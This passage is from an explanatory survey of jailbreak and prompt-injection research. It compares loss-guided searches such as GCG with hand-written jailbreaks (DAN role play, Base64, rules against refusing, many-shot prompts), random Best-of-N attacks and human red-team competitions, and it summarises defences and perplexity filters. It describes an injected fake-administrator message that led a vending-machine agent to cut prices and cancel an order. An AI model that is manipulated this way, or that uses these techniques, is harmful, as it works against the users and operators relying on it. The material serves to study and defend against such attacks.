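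Transfer to recent models from other companies looks weaker. The prompts that Wu and colleagues found on open models succeeded on only 10% of requests to GPT-5.4. Their search used ratings of whole answers and produced readable prompts, so the result doesn't directly measure how well GCG's strings transfer, but it suggests that access to an open model is a poor substitute for access to the target. An attacker who needs only one success may still find an open model useful, because searching on it gives the target's owner no warning.

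### How far hiding the loss protects a model

The Gemini results give a rough idea of how much hiding the loss would help. Without the reported loss, the attack's success rate against 1.5 Flash would have fallen from 65% to about 44%, still well above the 28% for the original injections. That is a real improvement for the defender, but the attack would also have taken 15 minutes instead of 60 hours.

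An attacker who can't see the loss can have a judge rate the text of the answers. This works well when prompts differ a lot in how often they succeed. In the earlier quiz example, prompts C and D revealed the capital 4% and 43% of the time, so a judge would need only about eight answers to each to tell them apart with a gap of two standard errors. Detecting a small increase in the probability of a rare answer can take tens of thousands of answers. Hiding the loss therefore hinders searches like GCG, which build a prompt from hundreds of tiny improvements, much more than searches that try large changes in wording.

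Hiding the loss also protects a strict model better than a lax one. While a model refuses everything, ratings of its answers give a search no direction. Geisler and colleagues needed the loss on a compliant opening to get started, and a company can withhold that loss. Once some answers are partly harmful, ratings can guide the search better than the loss, as they did in Wu and colleagues' comparison on Llama-2.

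Wu and colleagues' search, which was guided by ratings, used hundreds of complete answers per request. Against a closed model, each answer would require a query that the company could see. Withholding the loss therefore gives a company more chances to notice an attack, though this helps only if someone is looking for one.

The company can still see the loss and use it to find weaknesses before anyone else does, as Wallace and colleagues did at OpenAI. When a model returns only text, outside researchers lose access to the loss along with attackers, so they could not repeat Kapoor and colleagues' measurements of the probability of harm on such a model.

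## How hand-written jailbreaks work without a loss

Someone typing into a chat window doesn't see a loss, but Inie, Stray and Derczynski report in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023) that people published weaknesses in each major company's new language model within hours of its release. They worked from the text of the answers, what they knew about how developers train models, and each other's prompts.

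### What a person can read in an answer

A refusal often contains more than a plain no. Suppose the quiz assistant turns down three versions of the question about Australia's capital.

| Answer | What the user might try next |
|---|---|
| "Sorry, no spoilers!" | Something completely different |
| "I can't give answers while a game is in progress." | Saying that the game is over |
| "It isn't Sydney, but I can't say more." | Asking for another hint |

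The loss on "Answer: Canberra" could be about the same after all three prompts, but the wording of a refusal can suggest what to change in the prompt. The suggestion may be wrong, because the stated reason for a refusal isn't necessarily its cause.

Partial answers also show progress, but only coarsely. Trained annotators for *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) sorted answers into four levels: a refusal, an answer with no information, a general answer and a detailed one. Two refusals get the same score, so an attacker has good reason to try a new idea instead of changing one word at a time.

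The same researchers recorded 92 people trying to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story, with as many attempts as they liked. Of the 46 who rated themselves as less knowledgeable, 39 began by simply asking for the story. This always failed, as did the small changes that 21 of them tried, such as telling the model to override its restrictions. Only 11 of the 46 self-rated experts began with the plain request. Most of the experts borrowed ideas, and often keywords, from existing jailbreaks. The researchers showed nobody any examples, but the novices still came up with role play and false excuses, and theirs were more varied than the experts'.

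Half the participants could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. Their best results did not differ significantly from the other half's, though a comparison with only 46 people in each group could easily miss a modest benefit. Participants made at least 766 failed attempts, an average of more than eight each.

Outside experiments, people also learn from one another. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who attacked models in late 2022, including software engineers, an artist and a game designer. They describe attacking models as a manual activity that depends heavily on teamwork and is mostly done out of curiosity and for fun. They also call it non-malicious, but they recruited people who discussed their attacks openly online, a sample unlikely to include criminals.

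### Two explanations of why the prompts work

An attacker who knows how developers train a model can guess where its refusals will be weak. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons for these weaknesses.

The first weakness that hand-written jailbreaks exploit is called competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Suppose a user tells the quiz assistant to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase of agreement. The instruction looks harmless, and training discourages models from refusing harmless instructions. Once the model has written the phrase, a refusal would be an odd continuation, because people rarely agree enthusiastically and then refuse. The opening therefore raises the loss on a refusal, although the user never calculates it.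 GCG relies on the same effect, but it searches for tokens that make the opening likely instead of asking for it directly.

The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a vast range of text, but developers teach it to refuse using far fewer and less varied examples. If the quiz assistant practised refusing only in English, it may understand a question in Welsh without having learned to refuse it. The main example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 could read requests in this form, but its safety training probably included few or none.

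Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. They labelled the answers by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality. For several of the attacks, they also tested a control that kept the form of the prompt but removed the feature thought to make the attack work.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
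|---|---|---|
| The plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Instruction to open with a phrase of agreement | 22% | 0% |
| Control: instruction to open with "Hello!" | 6% | 0% |
| Rules that exclude the usual words of refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Control: the same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 for both request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 for the request only | 9% | 0% |
| Base64 for the answer only | 6% | 3% |
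| A combination of these and other methods | 94% | 81% |

The first comparison on GPT-4 used 32 requests and found 7 successes against 2, a difference that could be chance. The evidence for the rules against refusing is stronger, at 8 successes against 0. The Base64 results are harder to explain by mismatched generalisation alone, because an unfamiliar request mostly failed unless the answer was in Base64 too. Perhaps a model that has to start in Base64 can't easily start with its usual words of refusal. That would fit the later finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens.

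One objection to the two explanations is that almost any successful jailbreak fits one of them after the fact, so using them to design new attacks was a better test. The most successful prompt from a popular sharing site worked on 75% of the requests to GPT-4 but on none of those to Claude v1.3, while the new combinations worked well on both models. The support is still indirect, because nobody outside the two companies could check what the training data contained. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the account a hypothesis and says the causes are not understood well enough. Mismatched generalisation remains a common explanation, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes it in similar terms.

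The explanations also suggest that a more capable model won't automatically be safer. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't understand Base64, and the attack succeeded on only 3% of requests. GPT-4 understood it well enough to be vulnerable. Role play worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the sharing site's best prompt succeeded on 97% of requests.

### Jailbreaks in the wild

The jailbreaks that people shared in 2023 were usually long and based heavily on one another. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, all posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The 1,405 that users of those platforms had labelled as jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts.

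Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept posting them for more than 100 days. One Discord account refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days and adapted them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. The researchers grouped prompts with similar wording and found 131 families, 11 of which had at least nine prompts. Prompts in the earliest large family told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", who had no rules. Later families added fictional worlds, false claims of special permissions or a second character who always contradicted the first. Members of one Discord group asked each other not to post their prompts publicly, apparently so that developers wouldn't notice them.

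Shen and colleagues tested five jailbreak prompts from each large family on six models, using 390 questions that OpenAI's rules prohibit. The average success rate on GPT-3.5 was 68.5%, but the model answered 41.0% of the questions without any jailbreak. Many of the questions it answered without one asked for legal or financial advice or for political campaign material. The effect of jailbreaks is clearer for questions about illegal activity, where the success rate was 5.3% without a jailbreak, 51.7% with the average jailbreak and 100% with the best one. For campaign material, the average jailbreak had a lower success rate than the plain question.

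In *Don't Listen To Me*, a separate collection of 448 prompts had much lower average success rates, between 20% and 29% depending on the strategy, even though the study counted every answer other than a refusal as a success. The choice of questions probably accounts for much of the gap. Both studies found a weak positive correlation between prompt length and success (0.26 and 0.16 on the same measure). Only the correlation in *Don't Listen To Me* was significant, but Shen and colleagues had only 55 prompts to test.

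These results describe models from 2023, when one developer had already made its model more resistant to these prompts. Their average success rate was 68.5% on the March version of GPT-3.5 but 10.3% on the November version. The November version refused even to add 1 and 1 when some of these prompts contained the question, which suggests that OpenAI had taught it to recognise the prompts themselves. The highest success rate for any prompt fell to 47.7%, but random typos in 10% of the words raised it to 85.7%.

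Later researchers have partly automated the study of such prompts. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used a language model to compare jailbreak prompts with a list of known strategies and name any strategies missing from the list.

### Measuring a manual method by its loss

A researcher with access to log-probabilities can compute the loss for any prompt, including one written without using a loss. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) did this in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* for an attack that fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then ends with the real request. A person could write the exchanges by hand, though the researchers had a model without safety training produce them. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed with 5 exchanges and worked consistently with 256. The researchers had to leave Google's models out of their comparison because Google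 didn't provide log-probabilities for them.

As the number of examples n rose, the average loss on a set of harmful answers followed a power law:

average loss = C × n^(−α) + K

C sets how high the loss starts, α sets how fast it falls, and K is the level it can't fall below. For example, someone might fill a prompt with invented exchanges in which a quiz assistant reveals answers. For the target "Answer: Canberra", C might be 12 and α might be 0.5.

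| Examples | Loss if K = 0 | Probability of target | Loss if K = 2 | Probability of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.000006 | 14 | 0.0000008 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0025 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 64 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 3.5 | 0.03 |
| 256 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 2.75 | 0.06 |

With K at 0, going from one example to four makes the target about 400 times as likely. Anil and colleagues chose log-probabilities because they show such early progress, and used the curve to judge defences. Training against the attack raised C but left α about the same. In the example, doubling C would raise the number of examples needed to reach a loss of 0.75 from 256 to 1,024, while halving α instead would raise it to 65,536. A defence that raises only C can therefore protect a model whose short context window limits the length of the prompt, but an attacker with enough room can overcome it by adding examples.

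*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B and treated the loss as a proxy for success, though it is a rather loose one for long answers. Anil and colleagues measured losses of around 500 for answers to requests about regulated goods. The model would practically never write those exact answers, but it gave other harmful answers to many of the same requests. The fall in the loss shows that the model is becoming more likely to give that kind of answer, but the curve can't be converted into a success rate.

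A lower loss on unsafe answers does not always come with more unsafe answers. *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the loss on unsafe answers fell in every model as Italian examples were added, with diminishing returns. The share of unsafe answers generally rose too, but for Google's small Gemma 2B it dropped at 32 examples. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), the harmfulness of Llama-3.1-8B's answers rose steeply between 8 and 32 examples and then levelled off. That measurement is uncertain, because a confused model may repeat harmful text from the examples and a judge may count it as an answer.

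A steep rise followed by a plateau is what one would expect if each example counts as evidence about how the assistant behaves. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), which deals with models that also take images, sets this out using log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harmful behaviour divided by the probability of safe behaviour:

final log-odds = starting log-odds + total evidence from the examples

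Harmful examples raise the log-odds of harmful behaviour, and harmless ones lower them. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 10,000 and each harmful example adds 0.5 to the log-odds. The probability of harmful behaviour is about 1.5% after 10 examples, 69% after 20 and 99.7% after 30, and further examples barely change it. But if every example added the same amount, the loss on harmful behaviour would eventually fall faster than a power law. The additive account is consistent with a power law only if later examples add less evidence than earlier ones.

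### How the two kinds of attack differ

The table compares a typical GCG suffix with a typical hand-written jailbreak.

| | GCG suffix | Hand-written jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the text | A short string, usually unreadable | Ordinary prose, often hundreds of words long |
| What the attacker changes | Single tokens, whatever they mean | Ideas, such as a role, an excuse or an answer format |
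| What the attacker needs to know | The weights of the target or of a similar model | How such models tend to behave |
| How others can reuse it | By copying it, or by running a new search | By copying it, rewording it or borrowing the idea |
| What a developer can do about it | Reject improbable text, or train against such strings | Train against the idea, and then against its variations |

The second row describes only the attacker's edits, though GCG suffixes seem to affect how the model processes the whole request.

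It is easier to work out which parts of a prompt matter when the prompt is readable. *Don't Listen To Me* removed parts of a prompt that had worked on three models. Changing the characters' names made little difference, but removing either the description of an immoral character or the ban on refusing cut the success rate almost in half. Someone adapting the prompt would know which parts to keep. Nobody can read a GCG suffix this way, so the attacker has to test it again whenever the setting changes. When Anil and colleagues added a GCG suffix to each of their examples, it helped enormously with no examples but much less as the number grew. A plain instruction to open with agreement helped at every length. The comparison is a little unfair to GCG, because Anil and colleagues did not rerun the search with the examples in place.

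Readable prompts don't necessarily transfer better. The sharing site's best prompt failed completely on Claude v1.3, while Zou and colleagues' suffixes often worked on GPT-3.5. When a readable prompt fails, though, its user can work out a new version from the model's answer.

Developers can block a single prompt fairly easily, whether it is hand-written or loss-guided, but blocking the method behind it is harder. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, and even a harmless request made through role play, but at least one other method worked for each of the 32 harmful requests. With GCG, an attacker who has the weights can search for a new string as soon as the old one stops working. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that the company told other developers about the many-shot method before publication and added mitigations to its own systems.

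### Borderline cases

A prompt's readability and authorship don't reliably show which kind of attack produced it. Xie and colleagues used a search guided by probabilities to find suffixes that look much more like ordinary text than GCG's do, so a developer can't count on a filter for improbable text to catch them. The attacks on Gemini's fine-tuning service combined both methods. People wrote the injections, and a search guided by the reported loss found the tokens to put around them.

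Other attacks automate a person's work without using a loss. *Don't Listen To Me* took 766 of its participants' failed prompts and had one language model rewrite them while another rated the answers for harm from 1 to 10. Within 100 rounds, 729 of the prompts had worked. The paper doesn't report how many would have worked if simply resubmitted 100 times, so the benefit of rewriting is unclear. The 37 that never worked were mostly short, direct requests, which suggests that the rewriting depended on a person having supplied an idea. Many other automated attacks also start from human ideas. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) lists several, including one built on 40 persuasion techniques that people had identified.

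Searching by ratings is also closely related to searching by loss. *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood* (2026) proves that, for a given prompt, the change that most increases the average harmfulness of the answers also most increases a weighted average of their log-probabilities, where each answer's weight is its current probability times its harmfulness. If the quiz assistant reveals the answer in one wording 3% of the time and in another 1% of the time, and both count as equally harmful, the first gets three times the weight of the second. A person who gets a partial answer and tries to draw out more of it uses their own judgment to do something similar.

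*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that needs neither a loss nor a cleverly written prompt. The attack randomly changes a request and resubmits it until an answer counts as harmful. Its results also follow a power law, −ln(success rate) = a × N^(−b), where N is the number of attempts per request and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The formula resembles the one for many-shot attacks, except that n in that formula is the number of examples within one prompt. Researchers can calculate the success rate by counting successful requests, so they can plot this curve for a model that returns only text.

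## Loss-guided attacks and human attackers compared

Researchers have compared human attackers with automated ones several times since 2024, but none of the main comparisons gives people and a loss-guided search the same access, number of tries and judge. One side can therefore do better for reasons unrelated to the loss.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Access to the model is the hardest condition to equalise. GCG needs the model's weights, and a person typing into a chat window couldn't do much with them. Researchers can at least compare the attacks that are possible at each level of access. They can also give human and automated attackers the same number of turns, since many automated attacks send a single message while people usually hold a conversation.

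The number of attackers matters too. If 500 people each have a 1% chance of getting the quiz assistant to reveal the capital of Australia, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3%. A search that succeeds in 70% of its runs would look worse if researchers ran it only once, but four independent runs would do about as well as all 500 people.

Giving people and machines the same number of tries favours people, who can think for ten minutes before each one. Machines have the advantage when both get the same number of hours, because they can make thousands of tries in that time. Researchers can report both comparisons, along with the cost.

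A fair comparison also requires the same judge and the same rules for producing answers for both kinds of attack. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that the length of the answers alone could change a measured success rate by up to 30% when the judge matched phrases. Earlier papers on automated attacks had used at least nine different set-ups. Human attackers also judge answers informally as they work and can keep going when an answer is empty, while a search that stops at a low loss lacks this check.

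### GCG and human attackers in 2024

HarmBench is a collection of 510 harmful requests with a standard way of generating and judging answers. Mazeika and colleagues used it to test 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. They found GCG the most effective attack on robust models such as Llama 2, although it succeeded on only 31.8% of requests to the 7B version and 30.2% to the 13B. It succeeded on 5.9% of requests to R2D2, a model they had trained to resist it. Every attack and every model did badly in at least one pairing.

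These GCG results, from February 2024, predate the improved targets and scores described earlier. The 18 methods included a set of human-designed jailbreaks, but none involved a person who could read the model's answers and respond to them.

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared human attackers with automated attacks. Experienced red-teamers, who attack models to find weaknesses before others do, worked on 240 HarmBench requests against four defended systems built on Llama-3-8B. Each person had up to 30 minutes per request in a chat window that showed no probabilities. A second person started afresh if the first had only partly succeeded, and a third did so if a reviewer rejected the result. On three of the systems, the researchers also ran six automated attacks, including GCG and AutoPrompt.

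On those three systems, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the automated attacks, even though a request counted as an automated success if any of the six attacks worked. On the fourth, a commercial system called Cygnet, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests. Cygnet's developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, but in a different set-up, so Li and colleagues advise against comparing the two figures directly.

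Much of the gap may come from the extra turns people had. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, whereas every automated attack had only one. The researchers didn't limit people to a single message or give the automated attacks several, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from human ideas and how much from the extra turns. The automated attacks also ran with default settings, and a better search might have narrowed the gap. Geisler and colleagues later made GCG far more effective against circuit breakers, one of the defences tested, by scoring whole answers.

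In other ways, the comparison favoured the automated attacks. GCG and AutoPrompt had access to the model's weights, while the people saw only text. Successful human attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence, similar to the 20 minutes GCG needed for one prompt against a 7B model on an Nvidia A100. The human averages exclude failed attempts, though, and Li and colleagues say human testing costs orders of magnitude more. They present their results as evidence that the defences are weak, not as proof that people are better attackers.

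The study also gives a reason not to rank defences only by their resistance to GCG. Cygnet had looked more robust than circuit breakers under automated attack, but human attackers had more success against Cygnet.

Human attackers' results depend on what they know. In a separate test, the red-teamers tried to recover biological knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model. They had no technical training in biosecurity, and they succeeded less often than on any of the HarmBench tests, even though they had no 30-minute limit this time. Their success rate was still 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined.

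### Twelve defences and a public competition

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences in October 2025. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They used four methods: GCG, an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, a search run by language models, and a competition for human attackers. The next table gives the results of the automated attacks. Where it shows a range, the range covers four underlying models.

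| Defence | What it does | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Search | 47–99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | 69–100% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupts the model's processing of harmful text | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
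| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detects suspicious text | Search | 81–94% |
| PromptGuard | Detects suspicious text | Search | 75–99% |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | Search | 49–71% |
| Model Armor | Detects suspicious text | Search | 56–90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether an input makes a model forget a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
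| MELON | Runs the system again without the user's request and compares its actions | Search | 71–95% |

The lowest figure in every range is for GPT-5 Mini. Even without a defence, the search succeeded against that model only 75% of the time, so some of the apparent protection came from the model rather than the defence. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would produce high success rates against it too.

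In the competition, over 500 people tried to plant injections in text that an AI agent would read while doing a task for a user, such as a calendar entry or a message. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt. The organisers offered $20,000 in prizes and gave more points for shorter injections, which encouraged people to keep refining attacks that already worked. The participants didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

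Twenty-nine scenarios appeared in both the competition and the tests of the search. In each one, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

The human score combines the attempts of hundreds of people, while the search score comes from a single run. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and say that several independent runs would probably improve the search's results considerably, because results vary so much between runs. The human score also doesn't show how often people failed, because a scenario counted as a success if any submission worked. Against Spotlighting, between 0.4% and 43.7% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model.

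Comparing the search with individuals is fairer, but only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two people succeeded in fewer than the search did. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others. The results suggest that the search was about as good as a committed participant and much worse than a crowd.

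### What the competition says about loss

The search behind the 69% figure didn't use a loss, so the figure is not a result for loss-guided attacks. One language model proposed new injections after seeing earlier attempts, and another read the system's responses, wrote comments and scored each injection from 1 to 10. Nasr and colleagues say that log-probability was not useful as a score here, but they don't explain why. One possible reason is that the agent had to take particular actions, often after some reasoning. The probability of the final action may then depend mostly on the text before it, as with the reasoning models discussed earlier.

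The attacks trained by reinforcement learning used a loss. A language model wrote an injection or jailbreak, received the response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. Training then made it more likely to write text that scored well. For StruQ, the score was the perplexity of a fixed target phrase. For RPO and circuit breakers, it combined the perplexity of a harmful target text with a classifier's rating of the answer. For Data Sentinel, it was based on the perplexities of the target text and the secret key.

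These attacks reached some of the highest success rates in the study. Their candidates, unlike GCG's, are whole passages written by a language model, and a loss helps to score them. The study used GCG once, against RPO, where it succeeded on 96% of requests, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. Both figures are far above GCG's results in HarmBench, so the choice of model and defence can matter more than the choice of attack.

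Nasr and colleagues used loss-guided attacks on four defences, but no human attackers were tested on those four. Their study therefore reports strong results for both kinds of attack without comparing them on the same defence.

In the StruQ test, the attacking model also learned to exploit its score by repeating a string many times, which made the target model more likely to echo it. In the quiz example, a user could lower the loss on "Answer: Canberra" by typing it 40 times, but would learn nothing when the model repeated it. Any automated search can produce the misleading scores described earlier, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

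### Search with neither loss nor insight

An attack that makes random changes shows how much an attacker can achieve through persistence alone. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* tests this with 159 HarmBench requests. The attack scrambles characters, changes capitalization and adds typos, and it doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones.

| Model | Success within 10,000 tries |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% |
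| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% |

Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet each unmodified question once succeeded on only 0.6% of requests. The researchers read every answer that their automated judge flagged, so false positives are less of a concern than in most experiments with thousands of tries. However, they counted partial answers as successes.

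After 500 tries on text requests, success rates with the random changes were between 3.5 and 22 times as high as those from resampling the original request, so the changes do more than add extra tries. They probably produce inputs that the model's safety training covered less well, as in the account of mismatched generalisation.

Progress slows, however. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 41% of requests within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. A curve of the kind described earlier, drawn through those two points, would reach 90% only after about 220,000 tries. That estimate goes well beyond the data, but it shows why an attacker would want to know which failed tries came close to working.

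The successful prompts are also unreliable. When the researchers resubmitted prompts that had worked once, using the same sampling settings, they got harmful answers only about 30% of the time, so many of the original successes must have been partly luck. This matters more to an attacker who wants to share or reuse a prompt than to one who needs a single answer.

These results set a high baseline for any person or search that makes hundreds of tries. In Geisler and colleagues' tests, GCG with its usual target succeeded on 2% of requests against a model defended with circuit breakers. In a separate test, random typing errors succeeded on 52% against such a model. The two tests used different requests and judges, and GCG was judged on one final answer, while the random attack could use any of 10,000. Even so, anyone who relied on the GCG result would have greatly overestimated the defence.

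### Adding a search to a hand-written prompt

An attack can also combine hand-written prompts with a loss-guided search. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) wrote prompts that could hold any harmful request, then used a search to find a string to add at the end. The search made random changes to the string and kept those that raised the log-probability of the first word of a compliant answer. For difficult requests, it could start from a string that had already worked on an easier one.

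The table gives success rates on 50 requests. A dash means that the researchers list no separate result.

| Model | Prompt alone | With the search | With the search and a better starting string |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, with a prompt written for it | 72% | – | 100% |
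| R2D2, with a prompt containing an example | 90% | 100% | – |

The loss clearly helped on most of these models. On Llama-3-8B, the search succeeded on every request when it started from a prompt that a person reading the answers would have judged useless.

On GPT-4o and R2D2, the search was of little use until a person changed the prompt. The standard prompt never worked on GPT-4o, and adding the search barely helped. After the researchers rewrote the prompt, it succeeded on 72% of requests without any search. R2D2 also resisted the standard prompt, even with a search, because its developers had trained it on requests followed by adversarial suffixes, but it was very vulnerable to a prompt with a different structure.

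Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote the prompts in the "prompt alone" column by hand but used a loss to help choose among changes to them, so the table understates what the loss contributed. They developed the standard prompt by testing its rules one at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and checking the log-probability of the first target word. They revised the GPT-4o prompt in a similar way.

The table also doesn't show how well the search would have done without the prompt. The closest comparison is a result quoted from another paper, in which GCG alone succeeded on 54% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. On that model, the prompt alone never succeeded, and the full combination succeeded every time. This suggests that the prompt and the search worked better together than either did alone, although the combined attack used a different search from GCG and could restart several times.

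GPT-4 scored the answers, and only those with the highest possible score counted as successes. The researchers also inspected the answers and found that, on nearly all the models, fewer than 5% of the successes were false positives. They caution that even an answer with a perfect score may be of little use to an attacker.

Combined attacks of this kind need a loss that the attacker can measure. On GPT-4 Turbo, the log-probability of the most likely first token varied between about −0.66 and −0.54 across identical queries, so random variation could hide an edit that lowered the loss by 0.05. The search still worked, but less efficiently. Claude returned no log-probabilities, so the researchers reused strings they had found on GPT-4. Together with the prompt, these strings succeeded on 96% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on none to Claude 3 Opus.

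Attackers can also combine a hand-designed prompt with an automated search that uses no loss. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* adds random changes to a many-shot prompt with 100 examples. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the many-shot prompt alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests. Without the many-shot prompt, the random attack needed about 6,000 tries to reach a 74% success rate. Using the many-shot format reduced that number by more than 95%, to 274.

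### GPT-Red

The strongest recent result for an automated attacker comes from OpenAI's GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues described in July 2026. They trained this version of GPT-5.5 by reinforcement learning to attack other models, mainly to help make OpenAI's own models more robust. During training, GPT-Red could try an attack on a defending model, read the response and revise the attack. It also received ratings from judges and, often, the log-probabilities of the defender's tokens.

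The researchers compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the defending model. They removed the text that human competitors had planted in them and had automated attackers write replacements. GPT-5.5, without special training or a chance to test its attacks, did about as well as the people. It did better when it could practise on the defender, and GPT-Red did better still, with a much higher average success rate than the people.

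Practice on the target therefore gave an ordinary model an advantage over people before any special training. In another experiment, an attacking model that could revise its attacks after each response succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent tries. But the researchers report no version of either test without log-probabilities, so their results show the value of feedback as a whole but not how much the loss contributed.

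Wallace and colleagues add that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not consider. OpenAI also ran the comparison itself, using its own attacker and defending model. GPT-Red had trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models, which may have included GPT-5.1. If so, it had an advantage over the human competitors, although the scenarios were new to it. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent main models, which few other attackers could match.

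Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red had a higher average success rate than people. This is consistent with the earlier competition, in which people collectively broke every scenario, because a crowd can succeed on every scenario even when many individual attempts fail.

GPT-Red's attacks can also look like a person's. In one test, it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red sent the real agent a message that appeared to come from a trusted administrator. A developer who expected automated attacks to look like GCG's strings would not have recognised it as one. The message got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

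### Strengths and weaknesses of each approach

The table compares a standard GCG search, an expert working in a chat window, and a hand-written prompt with a loss-guided search added. GPT-Red fits none of the columns because it writes readable attacks without human help and may or may not depend on the loss.

| | Loss-guided search | Manual attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 20 minutes on one A100 processor per request, for a 7B model | About 13 to 17 minutes of an expert's time per success, plus the time spent on failures | An expert's time to fit a prompt to the model, then a search for each request |
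| Access | Weights, from the target or a similar model | A chat window | Weights or log-probabilities, from the target or a similar model |
| Coverage | As many requests as the budget allows, but only one form of attack | New ideas and long conversations, but only about 16 requests in an eight-hour day at 30 minutes each | As many requests as the budget allows, if the prompt suits the model |
| Readability | Usually an unreadable string | Readable | A readable prompt with an unreadable string |
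| Reliability | Varies greatly between models, and a low loss may come with a useless answer | Varies greatly between people, requests and models | 96% to 100% on the models in the table above, all from 2024 or earlier, but sometimes zero when transferred |

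## What perplexity filters catch and miss

A developer can often detect a GCG suffix without knowing what it does, because hardly anyone would type such a string for a legitimate reason. The search lowers the loss on the target text but doesn't limit the loss on the prompt, so a new token needn't fit the words around it. Readable strings are also very rare. If 100 of 32,000 tokens would read naturally at each of 20 positions, only about one in 10^50 possible strings would be readable. A search that ignores readability will almost certainly end with an unreadable one.

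Perplexity filters score how predictable a prompt is and block any prompt whose perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per token, is too high. They don't measure whether a request is harmful, so a harmful request in plain English passes as easily as a harmless one.

### How the filter works

The developer first chooses a model to score the prompts, either the protected model itself or a separate one. *LatentBreak* (2025), a paper that tests a jailbreak against several such filters, describes both options. The choice matters because an adversarial suffix raises the loss more sharply on some models than on others.

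The scoring model then computes the loss on each token of the prompt, and the filter averages these losses over the whole prompt or over short stretches called windows. If it uses windows, it takes the highest perplexity among them. The filter compares the result with a threshold. Developers often set this threshold by scoring many ordinary prompts and finding the value that only a small share, such as 1%, exceed. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary prompts. The service can reject a flagged prompt or send it to a slower, more careful check.

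A filter that measures loss over short windows can catch a suffix that an average over the whole prompt would hide. Suppose a user writes 80 tokens of ordinary English to the quiz assistant, with a loss of 3 per token, and adds a 20-token suffix with a loss of 10 per token. The average over the whole prompt is 4.4, but the average over a window containing only the suffix is 10.

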